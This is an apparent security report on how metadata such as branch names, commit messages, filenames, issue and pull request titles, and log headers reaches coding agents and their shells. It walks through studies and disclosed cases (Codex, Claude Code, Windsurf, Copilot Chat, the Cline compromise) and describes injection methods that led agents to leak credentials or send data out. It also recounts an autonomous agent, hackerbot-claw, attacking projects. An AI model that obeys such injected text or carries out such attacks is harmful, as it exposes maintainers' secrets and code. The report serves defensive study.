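- GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would have to allow the trigger explicitly. The company had originally planned to start in November.

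These changes reduce what an injected command can reach, but the runner still pastes values into scripts before the shell starts. The block on pull_request_target also doesn't cover workflows that start when someone opens an issue or posts a comment. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports that two security developers at the Python Software Foundation were still warning projects in November 2026 about triggers that strangers can set off.

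## Which metadata do coding agents read, and with what authority?

Anyone who opens a workflow file can see which fields its scripts use and check for a pull request title in the wrong place. A coding agent's harness also selects fields, but it does so in its own code, often before the user has typed anything, and few users ever see the result. The most detailed account of these choices is a September 2026 study by Li and colleagues. It covers 12 harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code, Moonshot AI's Kimi CLI and open-source projects such as Cline, Aider and OpenCode.

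### Content, role and scope

The study describes every context source by its content, role, and scope. The content is the text that enters the context, and the role is the message role the harness gives it. The scope is where the text applies, which can be a single session, every session in one project, or every project the user opens on that computer.

A commit message's authority depends partly on how the harness loads it. One harness might put the message in the system role at the start of every session in the repository. Another might fetch it only when the model calls a tool to read the project's history, so it arrives as tool output and disappears when the session ends. A hostile message has more authority and more chances to work in the first harness.

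### Tracing a marker to the model

Vendors rarely publish the roles and scopes, so Li and colleagues built a program called CORA to extract them. In its first stage, a language model reads the harness's source code and lists possible context sources, each with a claimed role and scope. The model can make mistakes, so a second stage checks each claim by running the harness.

To check a source, CORA modifies the harness to record every request it sends to the model. It then sets up a test environment containing the source and writes a random string, called a canary, into it. CORA withholds the string from the model that designs the environment, so that model cannot put it in the request by another route. CORA starts the harness, by default with a simple greeting as the user's prompt, and searches the recorded request for the canary. If the canary is there, the harness does pass text from the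 source to the model, and the canary's position in the request shows which message role that text has.

Finding a canary's scope takes three launches, two in the test project and one in a different folder. The canary has user scope if it appears in the requests from all three launches, project scope if it appears only in the two from the test project, and session scope if it appears only in the one from the first launch.

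This is strong evidence about what enters the context, because it comes from finding an exact string in a recorded request, whether or not the model obeys it. It is weaker evidence that a harness has no other sources, because CORA's first stage missed some of the sources that researchers found by hand. They spent 40 person-hours listing the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI, and CORA's first stage found 28 of the 30 in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI.

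Across the 12 harnesses, CORA identified 463 context sources. It set aside 161, mostly because nobody could put arbitrary text in them, and failed to build a working test for another 20. It verified the remaining 282, between 15 and 41 per harness. Of these, 183 (65%) entered the system role, which has the highest authority. Another 60 entered the second-highest role, nine the assistant role, and 30 the tool role, which has the lowest authority.

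These totals do not measure how much a stranger can write. Of the 282 verified sources, 97 were configuration files, 79 were add-ons such as third-party tools, and 68 were memory and rule files. Users wrote or installed many of these. The remaining 38 were environment and runtime information. This group includes filenames and Git data, but also items that no contributor can set, such as the date and the operating system.

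### Which harness loads which field

Li and colleagues list seven harnesses that put environment information in one of the two roles with the most authority. Six of the seven loaded filenames or Git information. A dash in the table means the study does not list that field for that harness.

| Harness and tested version | File listing | Git status | Recent commit messages | Branch name | Git user name | Role |
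|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.88 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | System |
| OpenCode 1.4.3 | – | Yes | – | – | – | System |
| Kimi CLI 1.33.0 | – | Changed files only | Yes | Yes | – | Second-highest |
| Gemini CLI 0.39.0 (nightly) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Second-highest |
| Qwen Code 0.14.4 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Second-highest |
| Cline 3.77.0 | Yes | – | – | – | – | Second-highest |

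The seventh, Codex 0.120.0, loaded the working directory's path along with the date, the shell and similar details. A path is made of folder names, and whoever packaged a downloaded folder may have chosen them.

The second-highest role is "developer" in OpenAI's interface and "user" in Google's. Gemini CLI therefore sent Google's models a list of filenames with the same formal authority as the user's request.

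An outsider has less control over some of these fields than the table might suggest:

- The Git user name comes from the settings of the computer where Claude Code runs, so it is normally the maintainer's own name. The one-line summaries of commits leave out the author, so this route does not deliver a stranger's author name.
- Git status lists files that are new or have uncommitted changes. The files in a freshly fetched pull request are already committed, so they do not appear.
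- Claude Code read the five latest commits when it started. A contributor's message is among them if the maintainer has just switched to the contributor's branch. If the project accepts the commit unchanged, the message can also appear in later sessions until newer commits displace it.
- Kimi CLI loaded Git information only for its "explore" sub-agent, a helper with a separate context to which the main agent can delegate a task.

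Claude Code put commit messages in the system role but put a project's rule file, where maintainers write standing instructions for the agent, in the user role. A stranger's commit message therefore formally outranked the maintainers' own instructions, which seems backwards for a maintainer who reviews outside contributions. By contrast, Cline and Qwen Code put rule files in the system role and gave filenames a lower rank. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation advises developers to place untrusted content inside tool outputs. A project's history may well be trustworthy when colleagues wrote all of it, but Claude Code ran the same Git commands regardless of who had written the commits.

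A harness missing from the table may still pass on names that other people chose. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, describes how Aider builds a ranked map of a repository from the names of its functions, classes and other symbols.

### What has changed since the tests

The table describes particular versions, and at least three of the 12 products have changed since. Li and colleagues report that Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to mitigate the reported threats, and that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings. Li and colleagues do not specify which sources the new versions removed or moved to another role, so a defender should not assume that a current version of Cline, for example, has stopped listing filenames.

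Claude Code users can remove the Git status snapshot from the system prompt by turning off includeGitInstructions, an option described on Anthropic's settings page. The option is on by default, and turning it off also removes the built-in instructions for making commits and pull requests. It was not a response to the study, because david-crespo's *Claude Code Default Git Instructions* (2026) describes it in version 2.1.69, an older version than the one Li and colleagues tested.

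### Room for a marker, but not for an instruction

When Li and colleagues moved from tracing canaries to testing attacks, they found that some sources could carry a canary but not an instruction, which they call a payload-capacity mismatch. A canary is short and does not have to mean anything, but an instruction usually needs at least a phrase. Shell environment variables and some folder names, for instance, accepted a short value but not free-form text.

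A field in the context is a useful channel for prompt injection only if it has enough capacity, which depends on how long it can be, which characters it accepts, and how much of it the harness passes on. A date has almost no capacity. A commit message can run to several paragraphs, but Claude Code read only a one-line summary of each, which still leaves room for a sentence.

It is easy to misjudge how much text a metadata field can hold. The researchers reviewed all 161 sources that CORA had excluded and concluded that it had wrongly excluded five of them. One was Aider's language setting, which the harness takes from environment variables on the user's computer. CORA had classified the setting as unable to hold enough text, but Aider checked only its length and character types, loosely enough that a natural-language instruction could pass. A pull request cannot normally change this setting,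 so the same error would matter more for a field that a contributor can write, such as a branch name.

### What the study's success rates measure

The study also reports attack success rates, but not for hostile filenames or commit messages. Li and colleagues focused mainly on escalation, where text from a source with a low role or narrow scope gets copied into one with a higher role or wider scope. This could happen if an agent saved part of a tool's output to a memory file that it loads in later sessions.

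CORA paired the verified sources and found 1,761 possible routes of this kind. It tested each route in two runs. In the first, it placed a test instruction in the lower source and checked whether the agent copied it to the higher one. It then deleted the original and relaunched the agent on an unrelated task to see whether it acted on the copy. The instructions asked for something harmless and easy to observe, such as including a particular phrase in the answer. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the instruction reached the higher source on 1,315 routes (75%), and the agent followed it on 1,034 (59%).

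The routes include memory files, settings, add-ons and environment information, and the study gives no separate rate for environment information. The study also measures a different problem, since a commit message that the harness has already put in the system role does not need to be copied anywhere before the model reads it. Li and colleagues offer the 59% figure mainly as a reference, because the result depends on the model, the task and where the instruction is placed. They add that handwritten instructions might do better than CORA's simple template.

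### Eight other agents, a year earlier

In September 2025, Lee and colleagues at KAIST studied when eight coding agents include directory listings in the prompts they send to their models. They intercepted the prompts and examined the agents' code, reverse engineering the closed-source products. Three agents always included a listing. The other five did so only after a further step, such as a tool call to list a folder.

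The listings covered every subdirectory of the project, so a project that includes someone else's code, for example as a Git submodule, would pass that person's filenames to the model. Lee and colleagues consider filenames a more practical route for an attacker than file contents, because nobody has to open a particular file.

The two studies found that three of eight agents loaded listings automatically in 2025 and three of 12 did in 2026. These counts cannot be added together because some of the agents Lee and colleagues tested may be among the 12 that Li and colleagues tested. Lee and colleagues withheld the agents' names because they were still reporting the flaws to vendors. The KAIST comparison also records how each kind of text reaches the agent and whether the user can notice it, but not its message role.

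The five agents that waited for a tool call were still exposed to the problem. Most coding tasks require an agent to look around the project, so it will probably see the filenames eventually. Waiting still helps somewhat, because a listing that the model requests usually arrives as tool output, which has the lowest authority, and the request may cover only the folder relevant to the task. An automatic listing can include filenames from folders unrelated to the task.

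### Why harnesses load this information

Harness developers have ordinary reasons for collecting metadata. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that language models are stateless, meaning they retain nothing between requests. The harness has to rebuild the relevant information and send it each time. Without information about a project, a model does not know which files exist or which branch the user is on.

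According to the blog post *Anatomy of a Claude Code Session* (2026), Claude Code has the branch name from the start, can refer to recent commits, and adapts its commands to the operating system. Without this information, the agent would have to use its first few tool calls to find it, which would take time and money.

However, this information is convenient rather than essential. Ark, the research prototype in the architecture study, sends the model a system prompt, the user's task, the project's rule file if there is one, and a history of recent tool calls. It doesn't automatically include a file listing or Git history, but the model can use a tool to get either.

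Cost also influences where the text goes. With prompt caching, model providers can reuse their processing of the opening part of a prompt if it has not changed since an earlier request. This gives developers a reason to put changeable text later in the prompt. Hermes Agent, for example, discovers some rule files as it moves through a project. *Harness Engineering* explains that the agent adds these files to tool results, which leaves the cached prompt unchanged.

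Anthropic's *CLI reference* describes a Claude Code option that moves details about the user's environment from the system prompt to the first user message. Its stated purpose is to improve cache reuse when different people or machines run the same task. The Japanese edition lists the working directory, environment information, memory paths and a marker for whether the folder is a Git repository among the details that move, but does not list commit messages.

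In both cases the text ends up in a role with less authority, but the reason is cost, and the cheapest place for text is not always the least trusted one. Claude Code loads its Git information at the very end of the system prompt, where a change doesn't invalidate the cache of the text before it. This still gives a stranger's commit message the role with the most authority.

### A published list of context sources

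Li and colleagues propose that each vendor publish a context manifest, a document listing every context source with its role, scope and loading rules. They compare it to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that users can check them for known flaws. Before running an agent on a stranger's pull request, a maintainer could check the manifest to see whether commit messages enter the system role. A security team could use manifests to compare products or notice that an update had added a source.

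The study describes environment sources as typically undocumented, but Anthropic is a partial exception. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* says that the Git branch, status and recent commits load at the end of the system prompt, and marks environment information as invisible in the user's terminal. In its worked example, this information takes up 280 tokens (the small units of text that models process), while the user's prompt takes up 45. Users can also run a command that shows how much text each category adds to their current context, but a user who suspects a particular filename or commit message needs to see the text itself. The page does not give the number of commits or mention the Git user name that Li and colleagues found in version 2.1.88.

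A manifest probably wouldn't help attackers much with open-source harnesses, because anyone can already read the code or trace a canary as the researchers did. Closed products are harder for outsiders to check. Li and colleagues obtained Claude Code's source from a file included in its public npm package, but defenders can't rely on every vendor to distribute such a file.

A manifest written by hand for one version of a harness could soon be wrong, because harnesses change quickly and a small update can give a source a different role. For example, mods, a type of add-on for Claude Code, can attach text to the user's prompt. Claude Code sent this text as a system message until November 4, 2026, when it began keeping it in the user's turn (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code's changelog has entries for six other dates from October 30 to November 10. Vendors would therefore need to update the manifest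 with each release and test it against the requests that the harness actually sends.

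## What has gone wrong in deployed coding agents?

A manifest of context sources would cover only the text a harness sends to the model. Harnesses also put metadata into shell commands, for example to fetch the right branch. Researchers have found serious flaws in how both Codex and Claude Code do this.

### A branch name in Codex

In the cloud version of Codex, a developer picks a repository and a branch, then describes a task. Codex sets up a container, an isolated environment for running programs, and copies the repository into it using a GitHub token that lets it act on the developer's behalf. Researchers at Phantom Labs, the security company BeyondTrust's research arm, found that Codex put the branch name in a shell command during this setup without sanitising it. A command hidden in the name could run while the container cloned the repository and could capture the token, according to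 SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*.

The token expired quickly, but by default it gave broad access to the developer's GitHub account. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes how the researchers could extract it through the task's output or a network request. They also found that mentioning Codex in a pull request comment started a separate container for the review, and that a hostile branch name could expose that container's token too.

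Anyone who could create a branch in a shared repository could therefore target every colleague who ran Codex on it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the attack against multiple users of a single repository. They also padded the branch name with blank Unicode characters so that Codex's interface showed only "main", the usual name for a project's main branch, and a developer who checked it before starting the task would have seen nothing wrong.

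According to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*, BeyondTrust reported the flaw on December 16, 2025, and OpenAI released a first fix a week later. OpenAI had stronger protections in place by January 30, 2026, and rated the flaw critical on February 5. BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw publicly on March 30. By then, OpenAI had improved its input checks and shell-command escaping. It had also limited what the tokens could do and how long they lasted, which would reduce the damage from a similar flaw. The published accounts describe a demonstration by researchers rather than an actual theft.

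### An email address in Claude Code

At startup, Claude Code used to build a shell command containing the email address from Git's settings. That address is normally the user's, but Git also reads a settings file inside the project folder, and a value there overrides the user's own. OSV's *GHSA-j4h9-wv2m-wrf7* (2025) explains that an attacker who controlled this file could replace the address with a command, which Claude Code would run. The flaw is CVE-2025-59041, with a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

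Git does not copy the settings file when cloning a repository, so the victim would have had to receive the folder some other way, perhaps as an archive. This makes the attack less convenient than one that needs only a branch name. However, the command ran before the user had answered Claude Code's prompt about whether to trust the folder, so answering "no" would not have prevented it.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, reported the flaw. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.105, which avoids running commands built from untrusted settings and validates and escapes the values it uses. The advisory recommended that users who could not update open only trusted folders and inspect the settings file first.

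### Why a better-behaved model would not have helped

In both products, the shell ran the command while the harness was setting up, before the model had received the branch name or the email address. The model therefore had no chance to refuse, and both flaws would have existed even if it never followed hostile instructions.

A vendor could run thousands of prompt injection tests on a model and learn nothing about these flaws, because they were in the harness's code. A programmer could find them by taint tracking, which is also used on build pipelines. The repairs were conventional too, and they can be complete because a shell's grammar is fixed.

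Command injection is an old mistake, but it exposes more in a coding agent than in a tool with less access. Codex could act on a developer's GitHub account because it needed to clone private code and open pull requests, and Claude Code ran on the developer's own computer.

### Filenames in Windsurf and Copilot Chat

In 2025 the security company Tenable reported that two coding assistants could take instructions from a filename: Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, and GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant inside Microsoft's VS Code editor. Both added the project's filenames to the user's prompt, so a filename phrased as an instruction reached the model with the user's request.

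In both demonstrations, the user did not have to open the file. Tenable used the filename only to direct AI assistants to the file's contents, where it had put longer instructions. A length limit on filenames therefore protects less than it seems to, because even a short name can direct an agent to other text.

Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a test in which the user asked for help getting started with the project. The agent read the file, followed the instructions in it, and sent information about the project to an outside website. It used its tool for reading web pages, which ran without the user's approval. Tenable tested Windsurf version 1.10.7 with Windsurf's own SWE-1 model. The flaw, CVE-2025-36730, has a medium severity score of 4.6, based on the assumptions that the user takes an active part and that the loss of confidential data is limited.

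Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports a similar result for version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Any user message, even a greeting, could trigger the attack, which made the agent run a script that sent a file from the computer to an outside server. The attack did not always work, which Tenable attributes to randomness in the model or to other protections. The advisory does not give a success rate.

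Some of the agent's actions needed the user's approval. Tenable argues that users may approve requests quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script is plausible in a new project. It also describes a tradeoff for the attacker, who must rely on more approvals to add fewer files to the project.

Copilot Chat had apparently escaped the filename, but Tenable's record of the prompt shows that the filename was still in it. Escaping tells a parser to treat special characters as ordinary ones. It doesn't change a sentence made of ordinary words, so the model could read the filename as easily as before.

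### Does trusting a folder cover its filenames?

When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, the Workspace Trust feature in VS Code and Windsurf asks whether they trust the files' authors. On October 3, 2025, Microsoft told Tenable that it did not consider the Copilot Chat finding a security vulnerability and would not fix it, because the behavior matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. Tenable reproduced the finding again on October 20 and still published it as a vulnerability.

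There is a reasonable case for Microsoft's position. Once a user has marked a project as trusted, its build scripts and editor settings may be able to run code on the computer, so whoever wrote the project has easier ways to do harm than a strangely worded filename. On this view, the user made the important decision when they accepted the folder. The Claude Code email flaw fits this view, because the advisory stresses that the command could run before the user had accepted anything.

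Tenable argues in its Windsurf advisory that this is not a practical choice, because users who answer "no" lose the AI chat features and must accept the risk to keep them. This is awkward for people who want an agent's help with an unfamiliar project. They have to say they trust its authors before the agent can help them find out what those authors wrote.

The question also covers a whole folder, whose contents can change. A maintainer can truthfully say they trust their own project and later fetch a stranger's branch, which brings new filenames into a folder they have already accepted. Microsoft's argument is fairly strong for a hostile project downloaded as a whole, but it seems much weaker for a contribution to a project the user has good reason to trust.

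One of Tenable's suggestions would help regardless of who is right about this. In September 2025, Windsurf wrote that it was still thinking through a solution and believed that some existing protections helped. Tenable replied by proposing that Windsurf ask for the user's approval before its agent opens a web page. That would have given the user a chance to stop the data transfer, even in a trusted folder. Windsurf had not released a fix when Tenable published on October 14, three months after its first report.

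### Titles pasted into prompts

Many projects run agents inside workflows to sort new issues, label pull requests or review code. The prompts often contain placeholders for the title and description of the issue or pull request, and the same construction caused many security problems in shell scripts.

Daelman named the pattern in *PromptPwnd* in December 2025. Daelman works for Aikido, which sells tools for finding such flaws, and reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with this pattern. Titles, descriptions and commit messages all reached prompts. The most detailed example is the repository for Google's Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted incoming issues.

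Google's workflow put each issue's title and body in environment variables, as GitHub recommends for shell scripts, and then included their values in the prompt. As Daelman points out, using environment variables prevents command injection but has no effect on prompt injection, because the model still receives text written by a stranger.

The workflow also limited the agent to four shell commands. Three of them viewed, edited or commented on issues, and the fourth printed text. The workflow gave the agent secrets as well, which the agent could publish by editing a public issue. In Aikido's test, the agent wrote its credentials into the issue. A short allowlist therefore gives little protection if the agent can access secrets and one of the permitted tools can publish text.

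Aikido ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. The hostile text was in the issue's body, which has plenty of room for it. The title went into the same prompt, but the test did not show that a title alone would have been enough for the attack to work.

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published a set of attacks called "Comment and Control". One of them used only the title of a pull request to attack Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that looks for vulnerabilities in proposed code. Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), explains that the component inserted the title into Claude's prompt without sanitising it. The component also placed no limit on Claude's tools and let Claude's process inherit the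 workflow's environment variables, which included credentials. Claude followed the title's instructions, found the credentials, and returned them as a "security finding", which the component posted as a comment on the pull request.

A stranger could use this attack only on projects that give secrets to workflows started from a fork, for example through pull_request_target. Guan notes that such projects exist.

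The same publication covered two other agents, but neither case shows what a metadata field can do on its own. For Google's Gemini CLI Action, the researchers used an issue's title together with a series of comments. For GitHub's Copilot agent, they hid the text in an HTML comment in an issue's body, and the attack required someone on the project to assign the issue to Copilot.

The vendors made modest repairs. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.4, and paid Guan $100. It said that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", added security advice to the documentation, and blocked one command that the demonstration had used to find the credentials. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same information, and argues for an allowlist of the few tools that a reviewer needs. Guan also believes that the attack would still work with different wording,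 but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds that Google paid $1,337 and put extra warnings in the system prompt, but did not change the agent's tools. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation.

None of the three companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE number for these flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Projects still running an older version therefore had no official notice of the flaws. By contrast, the entry for CVE-2025-59041 lists the affected versions of Claude Code and the version that contains the fix.

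### The Cline compromise

On February 17, 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, the open-source coding agent, on npm. The events leading to it probably began with the title of a GitHub issue.

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to respond to new GitHub issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. The researcher Adnan Khan noticed the workflow within days. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), Khan shows that the workflow pasted the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt.

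Khan tested this in a copy of the repository. The title asked Claude to take a step that resembled routine preparation for its task, and Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt, although Khan does not say how many there were. That step ran code Khan had chosen. An attacker could have used it to control the machine running the workflow, whatever the model did next.

The workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, it shared GitHub's cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could push the legitimate files out of the cache, replace them with altered ones, and wait for the nightly job to load them. That job had the tokens for publishing Cline. The tokens were meant for nightly versions, but the registries tied them to the publisher or the package, so they also worked for ordinary releases. The later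 stages closely resemble the Ultralytics attack, but getting in required a persuasive sentence rather than a mistake in a shell script.

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. Cline did not act on the reports. Khan published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

While replacing its credentials, Cline then deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page its staff checked did not list that token, so it showed no active tokens. On February 10 Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything. Six days later somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0.

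The release could have been far worse. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed openclaw, a legitimate open-source project that users had not asked for. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. Its VS Code extension, which has many more users, was not affected.

Neither Cline nor Khan identifies the issue that the intruder used, so the first step is an inference in both accounts. Cline describes what an attacker could have done with an issue title but doesn't state that this attacker did it. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious path but says that the starting point is unclear. The timing supports the inference that the attack began with an issue. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3 that looked like traces of a known cache-tampering tool. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*,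 a reconstruction from public GitHub archives, attributes to the attacker a series of test issues that one account opened and closed in Cline's repository on January 31.

Cline has removed the issue workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens, and its staff now test whether revoked tokens have stopped working. Cline says its original design, which let a model with shell access process strangers' text, was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Any replacement for the issue workflows will be read-only and have no shell.

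### An agent on the attacking side

Ten days after the unauthorised Cline release, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the monitoring software company Datadog. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. It looked for weak workflows in well-known projects and tried both command injection and prompt injection, sometimes against the same organisation on the same day.

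*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, is Datadog's own account of one incident. At 5:26:25 UTC on February 27, 2026, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request in a public Datadog repository, adding a file whose name contained a command. One step of a workflow collected the names of the changed files, and the next step pasted that list into a shell script. Synacktiv had warned about untrusted text reaching a script this way, as the output of an earlier step.

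The command ran 17 seconds after the pull request opened, but failed. Datadog's system for checking incoming changes for malicious code, which uses language models, raised an alert 16 seconds later, too late to prevent the command from running. A second pull request with a similar filename arrived at 5:44, and this time the command worked. Two minutes later the attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch.

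Datadog's existing precautions stopped the attacker from getting further. The workflow's token could write to the repository, which it needed to do its normal job. But organisation-wide rules required a pull request for any change to a main branch and restricted who could alter release tags. They also prevented workflows from creating or approving pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues confirmed that the workflow exposed no critical secrets.

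Datadog merged a repair at 16:28 the same day. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the workflow now checks that the person who starts it belongs to the organisation, and that it passes values through environment variables. Datadog also reduced the permissions of eight workflow files. Sharma, who works for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for workflows, says Datadog responded within nine hours. According to Datadog's timeline, the repair came about 11 hours after the first pull request, or nine hours after the attacker's later attempts on another repository.

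Sharma reports two more cases that involved metadata:

- **Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent.** The attacker put a command in a branch name and left a comment that started a formatting workflow. Sharma infers that the command ran, because a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes and the next workflow received a corrupted name.
- **RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust.** The log shows that the shell began to run a command from the branch name, which then failed because of an encoding error. The workflow had access to a personal token that could have been valuable.

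In all three projects, a shell read the field. Lobacevski had publicised the same flaws five years earlier, and none of them depended on the defenders using a language model. The new part was that an agent apparently did the searching and attacking, which makes it easier to try old techniques on many projects.

### The injections that Claude refused

About two hours after the first filename attack, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in Datadog's main repository, where a Claude workflow assigns new issues to teams. The issue bodies contained instructions for Claude to set aside its existing instructions and, among other things, label every open issue and edit the file that records who is responsible for which code. Claude identified both issues as manipulation and continued its normal task. Hamsen and colleagues say that a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets or put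 code into the repository.

On February 28 the account tried something similar on the ambient-code/platform project. It opened a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, the project's rule file, with instructions to make an unauthorised commit and post a false approval. A second pull request disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines. Both times, the workflow loaded the altered file as trusted project information, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers. The workflow also limited Claude to commands for viewing pull requests, listing issues and posting comments, so it could not have made the commit anyway.

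These refusals are encouraging, but they don't show how Claude handles instructions in metadata fields. The attacker wrote in the body of an issue and in a project file, where there was room for long instructions that openly told Claude to disregard its real ones. Such text is relatively easy to recognise. The title that Khan tested on Cline's workflow was a short request that looked like part of the job, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it every time. The models, prompts and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which differences mattered.

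Ordinary permissions deserve more credit than Sharma gives them in concluding that Claude's detection was the only defense that held during the campaign. Datadog's branch rules limited the damage from an attack that had already succeeded, and Sharma's own account describes the tool restrictions that backed up Claude's refusal at ambient-code.

### How large was the campaign?

The two main reports disagree about the size of the campaign. Hamsen and colleagues count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments between February 27 and March 2, across nine repositories in six organisations. GitHub had removed the attacker's account by the time they wrote, but its full activity log was still available. Sharma dates the campaign from February 21 and lists at least seven repositories and 12 pull requests. Sharma published on March 1, during the attacks, and added to the post later, which probably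 explains the lower figures.

Sharma also gives three different totals for successful attacks on the seven listed targets: at least four, five, and at least six. The total is five if the failed command at RustPython does not count as a success, and six if it does. Sharma rated command execution at Datadog as only likely, but Datadog's account confirms it.

The most damaging attacks in the campaign did not depend on metadata, so securing every title, filename and branch name would not have prevented them. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and awesome-go, a popular list of software, privileged workflows ran code from the attacker's pull request. At Trivy, the attacker stole a token that gave access to the whole repository, then deleted years of releases.

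### The cases by field and reader

"Test" in the table means that researchers produced the result in a demonstration.

| Case | Field | Reader | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch name | Shell, during setup | Test: theft of a GitHub token | OpenAI improved input checks and escaping, and limited the tokens |
| Claude Code (CVE-2025-59041) | Git email address | Shell, at startup | A command could run before the user trusted the folder | Version 1.0.105 validates and escapes the value |
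| Windsurf (CVE-2025-36730) | Filename | Model | Test: project information sent to a website | None when Tenable published |
| Copilot Chat | Filename | Model | Test: a script sent out a file, in some attempts | None planned; Microsoft relies on Workspace Trust |
| Gemini CLI's issue workflow | Issue title and body; the test used the body | Model | Test: credentials published in an issue | Google fixed the workflow within four days |
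| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Model | Test: credentials posted in a comment | Anthropic blocked one command and updated its documentation |
| Cline | Issue title (probable) | Model | Unauthorised npm release, current for about eight hours | Cline removed the workflows and replaced its publishing tokens |
| Datadog | Filename | Shell, in a workflow | A harmless commit on a new branch | Datadog added environment variables and an author check, and cut permissions |
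| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Branch name | Shell, in a workflow | A command probably ran | StepSecurity reported the flaw to the project |
| RustPython | Branch name | Shell, in a workflow | A command started but failed | StepSecurity reported the flaw to the project |

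## Do logs, container labels and tool descriptions pose the same problem?

Outside code repositories, some agents read logs to find faults in running services, some read container labels to help developers manage packaged software, and many read short descriptions to choose their tools. Outsiders can write some of each kind of text, and it reaches the model much as a branch name does. The three settings differ in how much the agent needs the outsiders' text, which largely determines what a defender can do about it.

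### A request header in a Google Cloud log

A browser that requests a web page also sends headers, which are short fields describing the request. The User-Agent header normally names the browser, but the sender can put any text in it.

Gemini Cloud Assist, an AI assistant for Google Cloud customers, summarises log entries. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent a mock victim's service a request with instructions in the User-Agent header. Google Cloud logged the header. When the researchers, acting as the victim, asked the assistant about the log entry, it included a phishing link from the header in its summary. A general question about recent activity could also lead the assistant to the entry, so the victim did not have to select it.

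The attacker needed only a service reachable from the internet. The text was also hard to notice because the interface truncated log details unless the user clicked to expand them. Tenable believes an attacker could also have had the assistant look up a customer's cloud resources, but it presents this as a scenario rather than a result.

Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it was fixed. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), log summaries no longer contain clickable links and show the full address instead. This makes a phishing link easier to spot, but the model still receives the header's text. Google cannot stop the assistant from interpreting log messages, as Log4j's developers could with their software, because the assistant has to interpret logs to explain them.

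### False diagnoses in error logs

Some companies use agents to explain and repair faults, a practice known as AIOps. When something goes wrong, the agent reads the service's telemetry (logs, performance measurements and traces of how requests moved between components). It then works out a cause and either recommends a repair or carries it out.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider could control that repair. Outsiders can't edit a company's logs, but they can cause errors, and error records often include what the user sent, such as the address of a nonexistent page. The researchers built a tool that finds the parts of a website that accept input and sends them faulty requests containing a chosen text. On one test application, 120 requests produced 29 pieces of telemetry containing the text. The flood of errors can also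 set off the alert that starts the agent.

The injected text gave a false explanation of the errors and recommended a repair that fit it but would weaken the system, such as reverting to a version of a program with a known vulnerability. It contained no instruction for the agent to abandon its task.

The main experiment covered three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, which more often detected that the records made no sense. Both models are well over a year old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would be fooled.

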